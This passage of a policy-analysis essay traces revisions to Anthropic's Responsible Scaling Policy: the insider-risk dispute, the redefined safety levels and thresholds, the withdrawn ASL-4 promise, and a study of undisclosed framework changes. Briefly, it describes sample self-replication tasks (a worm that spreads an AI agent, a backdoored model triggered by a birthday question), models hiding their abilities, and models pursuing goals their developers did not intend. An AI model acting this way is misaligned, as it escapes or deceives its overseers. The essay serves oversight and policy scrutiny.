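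Karnofsky made the second argument too. He said the May update put Habryka's scenario outside the policy, and he doubted the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners. He found a definition of "insider risk" from the US government's cybersecurity agency that seemed closer to his reading than to Habryka's. He thought it made sense to treat everyone with authorised access as one group, wherever they worked, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons. Given the models' abilities at the time, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups.

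Habryka replied that nobody he had consulted outside Anthropic, including several people with computer security experience, read the word that way. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky did not think thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote is about access to systems that process the weights, which many more people may have.

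Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves. He was "not sure (even after asking around) why this is worded the way it is". His uncertainty is striking because he had worked on the policy full-time since January, and the wording determined whom Anthropic had to guard against.

His interpretation would partly answer Greenblatt's first objection, because fewer Anthropic employees are likely to have authorised access to the weights than to the systems that process them. But Anthropic did not publish that interpretation. The company can also settle the question itself, because its own officers interpret the policy.

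The narrower interpretation also weakened Karnofsky's defence against Habryka. If the requirement excluded only people with authorised access to the weights, it still covered most staff at the cloud companies, and Anthropic had to be highly protected against them. Karnofsky said his impression was that Anthropic met this standard, but that this was not his decision and he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security.

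Another commenter defended the cloud companies, saying that Amazon had designed its systems so that no employee could see customers' data and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka was not persuaded. Anthropic had published a paper on the protections that data centres would need, and he took this as a sign that existing ones did not yet have them.

The exchange ended without agreement. Habryka still thought Anthropic was probably falling short, but was not sure continuing was worth either side's time. He was 75% confident that a neutral judge would prefer his interpretation of the policy. Karnofsky was not convinced that his own reading was the unusual one, though he was not confident either. Habryka had suggested that Anthropic openly exempt the major cloud companies, or at least replace or define the word "insider", and Karnofsky said he would push for the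 next version to clarify or revise the requirement.

Habryka did not think that using the cloud companies was especially reckless. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year. He told another commenter that "what I do care about is the RSP meaning anything at all". The exchange supports his concern, whether or not Anthropic was in violation, because outsiders cannot check whether a company is meeting a requirement if its own staff are unsure whom the requirement covers.

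### How people inside Anthropic understood the requirement

In February 2026, Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disclosed further confusion inside Anthropic about ASL-3 security. Some people believed it was supposed to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time the company had. Others believed that Anthropic was not trying to withstand sophisticated insiders. He thinks the company probably meets that lower standard even without its limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which were one of its main security projects.

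This makes an innocent explanation of the May 2025 change more plausible. If staff had never agreed on what they were trying to achieve, someone had to settle the question before the company could claim to have achieved it. The old promise to address "most insider risk" was vague enough for people to disagree about it in good faith.

But the old footnote fits the stricter interpretation better. Anthropic had excluded highly sophisticated employees compromised by a state, which it would hardly have needed to do if it had already excluded everyone with access to the systems that process the weights. An ordinary reader of version 2.1 would have concluded that the requirement covered employees with access unless they belonged to that small group.

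Karnofsky's account also supports part of Greenblatt's suspicion. If the stricter goal was unrealistic, Anthropic probably did not meet it in May 2025, and temporary measures are less likely to have filled the gap. The company may still have followed its policy, either because the requirement did not yet formally apply to Opus 4 or because the Responsible Scaling Officer had already adopted the easier interpretation. But neither reason would mean that Anthropic had provided the security that version 2.1 seemed to promise.

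Anthropic's limits on outgoing data probably went beyond what the easier standard demanded. It also required a second person to approve each request for access to the weights, a control that applies to the employees it had just excluded. The evidence therefore does not suggest that Anthropic was only trying to pass its own test. These measures reflect well on its judgement, although the change still counts against its record of keeping its word. Anthropic could have told readers in May 2025 that its staff had disagreed about the old requirement and that it was choosing the easier interpretation. In the changelog, it explained only why it thought the excluded employees did not matter much.

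## Safety levels left undefined or redefined

The narrowed footnote of May 2025 changed one part of one level, but Anthropic had already made larger changes to the levels themselves, and it made more later. In 2023 it listed the controls that a dangerous model would need. In October 2024 it replaced the list with a description of what those controls should achieve, and in February 2026 it described only what sort of safety argument a developer should be able to make. Critics think the requirements became so loose that Anthropic could hardly fail to meet them. Anthropic says it dropped the detailed lists because they go out of date.

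### From a list of controls to a standard

In version 1.0, Anthropic described in some detail how it would protect an ASL-3 model. Staff would work with the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. The company would sweep its premises for signs of intrusion, limit how many requests each set of credentials could make, and set up decoys to detect attackers. Before a release, world-class experts would try to get dangerous help from the model, and Anthropic expected them to spend at least many dozens of hours on each subject.

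Version 2.0 left out most of this. For security, Anthropic now had to show that it was highly protected against a list of likely thieves, and for deployment, that its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Staff would set out the evidence in a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether it was good enough. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to adapt its safeguards more easily as it learned more about the risks.

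Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares the safety practices of AI companies, reviewed the new version in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). He first thought the security standard was too vague, more a discussion of security themes than a commitment to do anything definite. He also thought it failed the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses catastrophic risks from AI. A policy passes the test if it would still work at a company run by someone with LeCun's views.

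Greenblatt replied that Anthropic had dropped various details but had become clearer about the most important things, which were whom it had to defend against and how it should check its defences. He was right about the checks but only partly right about the attackers, because a footnote in version 1.0 had already named hackers, terrorists and industrial spies. Version 2.0 added employees, whom Anthropic partly excluded seven months later.

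Stein-Perlman then edited his comment to say he had changed his mind. He still wished that strong, specific commitments were the best approach, but he argued that tying Anthropic to particular protections would waste resources because nobody knew which would turn out to be most useful. He now preferred commitments about how the company would choose and justify its protections, and added that strong commitments of this kind require outside auditing.

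Version 2.0 did not provide that auditing, since its yearly outside review covered only procedure. An Anthropic employee told Stein-Perlman that no outside organisation could currently audit the substance. Someone from METR replied that METR was short of staff, but that the companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle. They added that Anthropic could do substantially more to help. Stein-Perlman's change of mind therefore supports Anthropic's dropping the list, but not its judging the results alone.

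Anthropic also did not keep a small promise from version 1.0, to publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures after RAND released a report on protecting model weights. RAND released the report in May 2024, and Stein-Perlman pointed out in October that Anthropic had never published the list. He was pleased that Anthropic had shared non-binding descriptions of its planned safeguards. Anthropic may no longer have wanted to be bound by a fixed list because it had learned more, but that does not explain why it failed to publish one.

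### The self-replication threshold

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, thought version 2.0 was weaker and vaguer. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology developed, but thought Anthropic was instead asking people to trust it to handle things appropriately. Commenters on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quoted his objections at length.

His main example was a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Version 1.0 gave five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to build a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, to spread an AI agent through a poorly protected network. Another was to retrain an open-source model to insult anyone who asked when its birthday was, but otherwise behave normally. A model passed a task by succeeding at least once in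 ten attempts, and it needed ASL-3 safeguards if it passed half the tasks.

Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and said they would almost certainly change substantially, so the threshold was less precise than it looked. Choosing different tasks could have made it much harder or easier to reach. The wording also confused careful readers. Stein-Perlman accused Anthropic of misdescribing the threshold in its test report on an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus. He apologised and withdrew the accusation after another commenter worked through the text and concluded that the company had not clearly changed its policy.

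Papadatos contrasted the self-replication threshold with a new one in version 2.0 for AI that can do AI research. The two thresholds address different dangers. Anthropic added the research threshold and separately turned self-replication into a "checkpoint", rather than redefining one as the other. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare safeguards faster, but the model would not automatically need ASL-3.

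Under version 1.0, a model that passed half of the replication tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards, but after the demotion in version 2.0 it might not. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold to have something in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought models at that level needed ASL-3. That judgment may well be right, but the changelog gives no evidence for it. The new research threshold was an improvement, because version 1.0 had mentioned that danger only in its early guesses about ASL-4.

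### The promise to define ASL-4

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic defined safeguards only up to ASL-3. It promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, ASL-5 before it trained ASL-4 models, and so on. For each new level, it would describe the dangerous abilities and design "warning sign evaluations", tests that show when a model is getting close to having those abilities. This way, the company would always have rules for its next model without having to guess in 2023 at the rules for every later one.

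Hubinger relied on this promise in his 2023 argument about when Anthropic would pause. In the exchange quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed to the company's commitment to develop, by the time it reached ASL-3, conditions for halting scaling beyond that level.

In October 2024, Anthropic said it was still working on the thresholds for ASL-4. In version 2.1 it added some, including CBRN-4, which covered models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources and its own experts. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards, but deferred describing them to "a future update".

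On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises, because it was treating a model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to version 2.0, which had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic told Lovely that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

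Lovely added this response to the article and corrected it to note that a redline linked from Anthropic's page of past versions did discuss the change. But he maintained that the 2023 promise had been more specific, since it covered warning-sign evaluations as well as thresholds, and the policy still did not include them.

Version 1.0 supports some of what each side said. Its detailed statement of the promise mentions abilities and tests but not safeguards. Anthropic had kept part of this promise by May 2025, because it had described the abilities. For AI research, it had also named an early sign of danger, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, but this was a general level of ability and not the tests it had promised.

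The missing safeguards mattered more in practice. Anthropic had also summarised the promise more loosely as "define ASL-4", so readers could reasonably expect it to describe the safeguards too. In the same document, Anthropic guessed that protecting an ASL-4 model from theft would require new research and several years of planning, which gave it a strong reason to decide early what to build. But as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, and references to them disappeared in version 3.0. Mowshowitz lists the lack of preparation for ASL-4 among the old policy's failures.

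### Whether the promise had fallen due

A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accepted that Anthropic had changed its commitment. But the reader asked whether the company had technically broken the commitment, since it had applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 only as a precaution.

If "reaching" ASL-3 means having a model that definitely has the dangerous abilities, the promise had not yet fallen due. But the wording of version 1.0 set an earlier deadline, requiring Anthropic to define the ASL-4 evaluations before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 evaluations. Anthropic had designed the ASL-3 evaluations to give a warning before a model became dangerous enough to need ASL-3, so it could not wait until it was certain. By May 2025 it had replaced those evaluations, and nobody knows whether Opus 4 would have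 triggered them. But Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, which is very close to what the 2023 wording described.

Anthropic's better defence is that it had already withdrawn the promise. Another reader explained in a comment on the Obsolete article that Anthropic had replaced it with a commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it reached a new level, and had recorded the change in the changelog of version 2.1. Anthropic therefore broke no rule that was in force when it released Opus 4. But version 2.1 took effect less than two months before the release, and anyone who had relied on the promise since 2023 lost that assurance whether Anthropic broke the promise or withdrew it.

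When Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny, the spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update its policy at any time and pointed to the formal amendment process, which includes consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely replied in the article that the Trust appeared to be behind schedule. TIME had reported that it would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors. The list shows that one seat was empty, but not how many of the four directors the Trust had chosen. The formal process makes it harder for one executive to change the policy on a whim, but it offers less protection when the leadership agrees that a promise has become inconvenient, because the Trust cannot veto the change.

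Better knowledge is a weak explanation for this change. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it is hard to specify safeguards for models nobody has built, which is why it promised to define only one level ahead. In version 1.0 it also warned that ASL-4 would be hard to test for, because a model might hide its abilities. By the spring of 2025 it had a much more capable model to study and a better idea of what the next one might do, so the promise should have become easier to keep.

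### The thresholds for automating AI research

In version 2.0, Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research. A model reached it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress.

Anthropic defined a dramatic speed-up using effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in method. It estimated that between 2018 and early 2024, computing power for the leading models grew 4.2 times a year. Better algorithms added another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training added a factor of about 3. Together, these multiply to about 35 times a year. Two years of progress at that rate is 35 × 35, or about 1,200 times, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. A model would reach the threshold if the company saw or expected 1,000-fold growth in a single year.

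Papadatos cited the 1,000-fold figure but objected that quantitative benchmarks no longer defined the thresholds. The figure is a weak benchmark because the factor of 3 was an informal estimate and the calculation provides no way to tell whether a particular model caused the speed-up.

In version 2.1, Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold into AI R&D-4, for models that can do the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5, for models that can dramatically speed up AI development. Version 3.0 replaced both with a single threshold.

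| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic said it would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI R&D-4 (versions 2.1 and 2.2) | All the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Apply the ASL-3 Security Standard and write an affirmative case |
| AI R&D-5 (versions 2.1 and 2.2) | Dramatically speed up AI progress | Protect the weights from theft by states, at a minimum; probably write an affirmative case |
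| Automated research (version 3.0) | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Carry out its own security, monitoring and review plans; recommend protection from states and a strong safety argument to the whole industry |

An affirmative case is a written argument that a model is safe enough, so a company must do more than report that it found no sign of danger. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic said the case would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and explain how Anthropic had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. It would draw on evidence about the model's abilities, its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring.

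When Anthropic divided the threshold, it made one requirement firmer and another looser. In version 2.0, it had said only that it expected an affirmative case to be necessary, but now it promised to write one at AI R&D-4. It had also expected a model able to replace an entry-level researcher to need more than ASL-3 security, but now it required only ASL-3.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6

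In February 2026, Anthropic decided, with some doubt, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. The threshold's wording made such decisions difficult because it is unclear when a model can "fully automate" a junior researcher's job. A junior researcher writes code, runs experiments, notices when a result looks wrong and asks colleagues for help, and a model may do some of these things much better than a person and others much worse. The policy offered a simpler way to rule out weaker models, because a model that could not do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks could not have reached the threshold. If a model could do those tasks, Anthropic had to judge whether it could do the whole job.

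The old policy favoured protection when there was doubt, so Anthropic should have become more willing to apply the next requirements as its doubts grew. Whether it waited too long depends on how much doubt remained about Opus 4.6, which Anthropic judged for itself.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected to the procedure and did not argue that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold. Anthropic already seemed to him to be releasing models mostly because it found its own arguments reasonable, and he thought it was better to admit this than to pretend that it was deciding by fixed thresholds. He expects the same under version 3.0, in which, as he puts it, Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one.

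The judgement that Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4 was less suspicious than it might seem, because the opposite finding would not automatically have stopped Anthropic's work. The company had already applied the ASL-3 Security Standard to Opus 4, so the main new requirement would have been an affirmative case. Karnofsky described the pressure to avoid a positive finding, and Williams and Freund also mention it. That pressure was probably much stronger at AI R&D-5, which required protection from states. Still, finding that Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4 would have suggested that AI R&D-5 was getting closer.

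### What Anthropic dropped in version 3.0

Later that month, Anthropic replaced both research thresholds with one that uses the measure that had defined AI R&D-5. In effect, it kept the higher threshold and removed the lower one. A model that can replace an entry-level researcher but cannot double the pace of AI progress no longer triggers any requirement written for AI research.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also no longer promises an affirmative case. Anthropic instead recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" for safety at the higher threshold, and some of the same analysis may appear in its Risk Reports. It also changed the requirement to protect model weights from state actors into a recommendation. Mowshowitz understands Karnofsky to mean that Anthropic should not slow down merely because it cannot prevent the theft of its weights, even if its models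 have crossed the AI R&D-5 threshold.

These changes affected both Anthropic's duties and how it described them, although the new sabotage threshold makes up for part of the loss. Anthropic thinks that threshold will soon be most relevant inside the major AI companies, and the safety argument it expects to be able to make there covers much of what an affirmative case would have. But the old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, while version 3.0 lets it report a risk above that level and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead.

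Anthropic had learned from Opus 4.6 how hard it was to compare a model with a junior employee, which was a good reason to replace that description. But it is also hard to tell how much of a year's progress is due to one model, so the remaining threshold is not obviously easier to measure. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. AI R&D-4 had been an earlier threshold with less demanding safeguards, and Anthropic removed it without adding another.

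## How openly the changes were disclosed

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it did not mention that it was removing the AI R&D-4 threshold. The changelog entry was two sentences long and linked to the announcement, so readers had to compare the new version with the old one to notice the removal. But Anthropic did explain at length in the announcement why it was giving up commitments that had applied regardless of what its rivals did.

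Critics and defenders can both find examples like these, so judging Anthropic's candour requires knowing what share of its changes it disclosed and whether other companies did better. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute provides figures on both in *Silent Revision* (2026). Zhu collected the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, including every earlier version still available, and everything the developers had published to explain their revisions.

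### How the study counts changes

Zhu lists every statement in the earlier version of a framework in which the developer commits to a practice, however weakly. For each one, Zhu looks for the matching passage in the later version and records whether the commitment stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu then searches the later version for new commitments.

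A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly they are bound, what they will disclose, or what happens as a result. For example, replacing "we will" with "we may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another.

The study then classifies each change by what a reader would learn from only the developer's own account of the revision. A change is announced if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but does not give the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. Only the company's own publications count, so Anthropic gets no credit for the long essay Karnofsky wrote in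 a personal capacity.

Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. It announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The silent revision rate is the share of these changes that Anthropic did not announce. The strict rate includes partially announced changes in that share, which gives (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67%. The lenient rate includes only the 27 unannounced changes, which gives 27 ÷ 86, or 31%.

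| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
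| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions combined | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

### What Anthropic told its readers

Anthropic published a detailed changelog for version 2.0 that disclosed several ways it had loosened the policy. For instance, it no longer promised that its ASL-2 security would protect against distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. Anthropic explained that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need this protection. Zhu found that only 12 of the 79 material changes were not disclosed at all.

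One of those 12 was the softening of the pause commitment. In the changelog, Anthropic mentioned only the commitment it was keeping, so a reader would not have known that anything about pausing had changed.

In February 2026, Anthropic was more open about removing its commitment to pause. Zhu counts that removal as announced, along with the removal of a promise to delete a model's weights if the company could not secure them. The announcement did not mention deleting weights, but it did explain that Anthropic was replacing its unilateral commitments with more realistic ones.

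Some of the other changes in version 3.0 were harder to find. Without saying so, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards than ASL-2 but had no clear threshold yet. It also removed its plans for security audits from the RSP. A separate compliance document contains a more general statement about independent security reviews, but Anthropic did not direct readers to it in the announcement.

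Zhu classes another change as partially announced. Under version 2.2, a model needed a full assessment once Anthropic had increased its effective compute fourfold. The company announced that it would now publish Risk Reports every three to six months, but did not mention that a fourfold increase would no longer require an assessment by itself.

Zhu's counts also show that Anthropic became more likely to fully announce additions and less likely to fully announce changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment. In version 2.0, it fully announced 5 of 22 additions and 26 of 47 such changes. In version 3.0, it fully announced 14 of 26 additions and 13 of 56 such changes.

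The format of the second announcement may explain part of this. Anthropic organised it around the new parts of the policy, and staff who had spent a year designing those parts would naturally describe them first. Even so, readers learned more about what the company had added than about what it had given up.

The rates count every change equally, so they are a poor measure of candour by themselves. Version 2.0 has the better score, at 15%, but Anthropic deserves less credit for its candour in 2024 than that suggests, because it failed to disclose a change to the promise that many readers cared about most. It deserves more credit for its candour in 2026 than version 3.0's 67% suggests, because the announcement made clear that the old promise was no longer in place.

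### Changelogs and redlines

A redline lets readers find every edit without trusting the company's summary. According to Zhu, Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines. It has published them for five of its eight revisions (versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4), but not for version 3.0, its largest revision.

Zhu tested how much a redline adds by tracing the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marked all five, but the changelog and the note on Anthropic's website left two unclear or unmentioned: how the company uses employees' feedback on Risk Reports, and which models it compares an internal model with when deciding whether a Risk Report must cover it.

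Anthropic said that its two main updates in version 3.1 did not significantly change the policy's substance and that the other edits were for style and clarity. Outsiders can use the redline to check that description and disagree with it. But the redline does not separate important edits from trivial ones or explain what they mean. Readers still had to work out for themselves whether each of the two changes that the written accounts had left unclear strengthened or weakened the commitment.

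Anthropic could have listed the old commitments and stated what had happened to each. Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2, so the list would have been long but manageable. A redline would have been less useful because the policy was completely rewritten. Almost every line would have been marked as deleted or new, and readers would have learned little more than they could by opening both documents.

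In version 2.2, which was in force while staff were writing version 3.0, Anthropic had also promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". For version 3.0, it published two sentences and a link to an announcement. On a plain reading, this fell short of the promise, because neither the sentences nor the announcement listed the differences. Anthropic had promised more than a summary, though it could reply that a summary was enough for a rewrite. In version 3.0, it again promised to record the differences between versions.

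When Anthropic dropped the ASL-4 promise in March 2025, it said so in the changelog inside the policy document. But Anthropic mentioned only the new commitment that replaced the promise in the note on its website, so people who relied on that note would not have learned that a promise had been withdrawn. This is why Lovely could complain that the main version history did not flag the change.

Anthropic was more open about its changes in the latest changelog. The July 2026 entry for version 3.4 lists five changes, so readers do not have to search for them, and gives reasons for most of them. Anthropic acknowledged that fewer employees would be guaranteed access to the fully unredacted Risk Reports, and explained that some information was too sensitive to share across a growing company. It also admitted that the threshold for automated research had been difficult to define.

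Zhu wants regulators to require this kind of list from every developer, showing each material change and its direction. California requires a developer to justify a material change, and the European Union's code of practice calls for a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed. A company can satisfy either rule with a general description. Zhu found no sign that silence became less common after California's law took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions with an account and 67% for the five later ones, but eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect.

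### How other developers compare

Across the eight revisions that developers explained in some way, Zhu found that they made 64% of material changes silently under the strict standard and 30% under the lenient one. The rates for Anthropic's two revisions are close to these averages. OpenAI's rates of 57% and 24% are similar to those for Anthropic's first major revision. OpenAI also left an important change out of its twelve-item changelog. It had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but it made such testing discretionary.

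The averages include Anthropic. Counted separately, 62% of the changes across its two revisions were silent on the strict standard, compared with 66% for the other developers that published an account. On the lenient standard, the figures are 24% and 35%. Anthropic was therefore somewhat more likely than the others to at least hint at a change, but about as likely not to explain it fully.

This comparison leaves out xAI. The company published no account of any of its four revisions, so the study gives it no silent revision rate, even though xAI did not tell readers about any of its 88 material changes. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the lenient rate from 35% for the other developers to 53% with xAI included.

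One of xAI's changes shows why the lack of an explanation matters. Until June 2026, the company said it would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. It then replaced this limit with a general statement about acceptable risk. It may have found the test flawed, or it may have wanted more freedom to release models. According to an earlier assessment of the twelve frameworks, which Zhu cites, outsiders cannot tell adaptation from weakening when a company publishes no changelog. A company might improve its safety practices while simplifying the document that describes them.

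Anthropic compares less well on the direction of its changes. Excluding additions, 88% of its material changes in the study weakened, removed or moved a commitment, compared with 67% for the other developers and 75% overall. Anthropic's starting point may explain part of the difference. Zhu traced 73 commitments from version 1.0 and 69 from version 2.2, while no other developer's earlier version had more than 49. A company that makes many firm promises has more to loosen and little room to strengthen those already written in the strongest terms.

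Across all developers, Zhu found that 70% of changes that loosened a commitment were silent on the strict standard, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Companies may be reluctant to draw attention to bad news, or the people who write the accounts may be most interested in the new measures. On the lenient standard, the gap almost disappears. Developers usually gave some hint that they had loosened a commitment, but were less likely to say so plainly.

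Anthropic does not fit the overall pattern. On the strict standard, it was silent about 62% of the commitments it loosened and 64% of those it strengthened. This is weak evidence because it strengthened only 14 commitments in the two revisions, but it gives critics little support for claiming that the company consistently hid the loosened commitments and publicized the strengthened ones.

### How far to trust the figures

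Claude models did most of the coding, so Anthropic's own products helped assess its candour. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually in the first round and later re-examined 249 for which repeated runs had given conflicting results, but no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu also wrote the rules and settled the disagreements, so another researcher might have coded some changes differently.

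The hardest decision was whether a vague mention counted as an announcement. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries, and their agreement with Zhu on this question was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. They agreed much more often on whether a change was completely silent.

The lenient rate also changed a lot as Zhu refined the coding, falling from 53% to 30% across all developers, mainly because Zhu decided that many changes had been partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting by section instead of by individual commitment lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Anthropic's exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the broader finding that a reader who relied on the company's accounts would have missed a large part of what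 changed.

Zhu does not treat omissions from a changelog as concealment. The people who write one may describe a revision by theme, as they understood it, and overlook many of the individual commitments affected. Someone who replaces a whole chapter may not think of each deleted sentence as a separate decision. This could explain the dropped list of abilities better than the softened pause commitment in 2024, because Anthropic's staff knew that outsiders cared about pausing.

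The study did not trace the May 2025 change to the security requirement. Anthropic published a redline for that revision, so Zhu assumes that none of its changes were silent. A perfect score would be fair for the wording, since Anthropic marked the edit and gave reasons for it. But a company can disclose every edit and still leave out facts people need to judge the change. Greenblatt wanted to know how many employees the new footnote excluded and whether the company had met the old requirement.

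### Why openness attracts criticism

Critics can more easily find fault with a company that announces its changes. Suppose two companies each weaken 20 commitments, and one announces 16 of the changes while the other announces 4. If critics notice every announced change and half of the rest, they will find 18 at the first company and 12 at the second. The more open company will appear to have weakened 50% more commitments.

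In the dispute over the security footnote, for example, Anthropic had marked the change and published its reasons, so Greenblatt could challenge them nine days later. Meta, by contrast, replaced its framework in March 2025 without changing the version number. Zhu found that the new file deleted words that had covered models matching the most advanced ones, which narrowed the scope of the whole framework. A reader who had not saved the old file would have had little chance of noticing. Anthropic also replaced two files without changing the version number, but it changed only a link and a line in a table of contents.

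Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing redlines, even when they reveal unwelcome changes. A company that wanted to hide its changes would be less likely to publish them. If outsiders penalise the changes they find and give no credit for the disclosure, companies will learn to disclose less. Openness can also improve the policy. After Anthropic released version 3.0, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic revised both within six weeks.

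A simple count of known changes would be unfair to Anthropic, because Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA have each published only one numbered or dated version of their frameworks, so critics have no later version to check for broken promises. But Zhu's finding that Anthropic mostly loosened its commitments does not depend on how much the company chose to reveal, since Zhu compared the texts themselves. Anthropic also gave critics the least help with the revision where they needed it most.

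## What has happened since the pause commitment was dropped

In the nine months after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic disclosed more about its models' dangers than before and finished several safety projects on time. But there is no public evidence that the new rules made it delay a model. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research. At roughly that point, version 2.2 would have required it to protect its models from state-backed thieves. The new policy let it continue, and it chose to delay its next model.

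### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. The edits to the threshold for automated research were the most important, because the remaining promises to delay depend on that threshold.

In version 3.0, a model reached this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress itself. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the second meaning, which makes the threshold harder to reach because progress also depends on computing power, so researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily advance AI twice as fast. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81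 times.

Version 3.4 addressed a different case, in which AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose that AI progress would have slowed to half its old speed without the tools, and that they bring it back to the old speed. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which it wants to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and argued that a steady trend might continue. But half the company's progress would already come from AI systems, so it would have good reason to worry about how well its staff understood the work.

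These edits made the threshold harder to reach, so a reader could suspect that Anthropic was trying to avoid reaching it. That seems less likely now, because Anthropic reported meeting the threshold four months after the last edit.

The other changes made the policy stricter in some ways and looser in others. Version 3.2 strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust's role in outside review and required Anthropic to brief it regularly. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic had earlier described it as the point where a model could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new threshold requires a more capable model, able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

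Version 3.4 also allowed a Risk Report to describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, because Anthropic wanted its staff to have time to be thorough. Anthropic also required itself to disclose every redaction, and it confirmed that different outside reviewers could see different parts of a report, so no single reviewer has to see the whole report.

### What became of the Roadmap's goals

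The Frontier Safety Roadmap was supposed to put pressure on Anthropic through the risk of embarrassment instead of the threat of a pause. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives old goals in their original wording, so outsiders can check how that has worked.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome by October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met; Anthropic chose two projects |
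| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; Anthropic set no follow-up goal |
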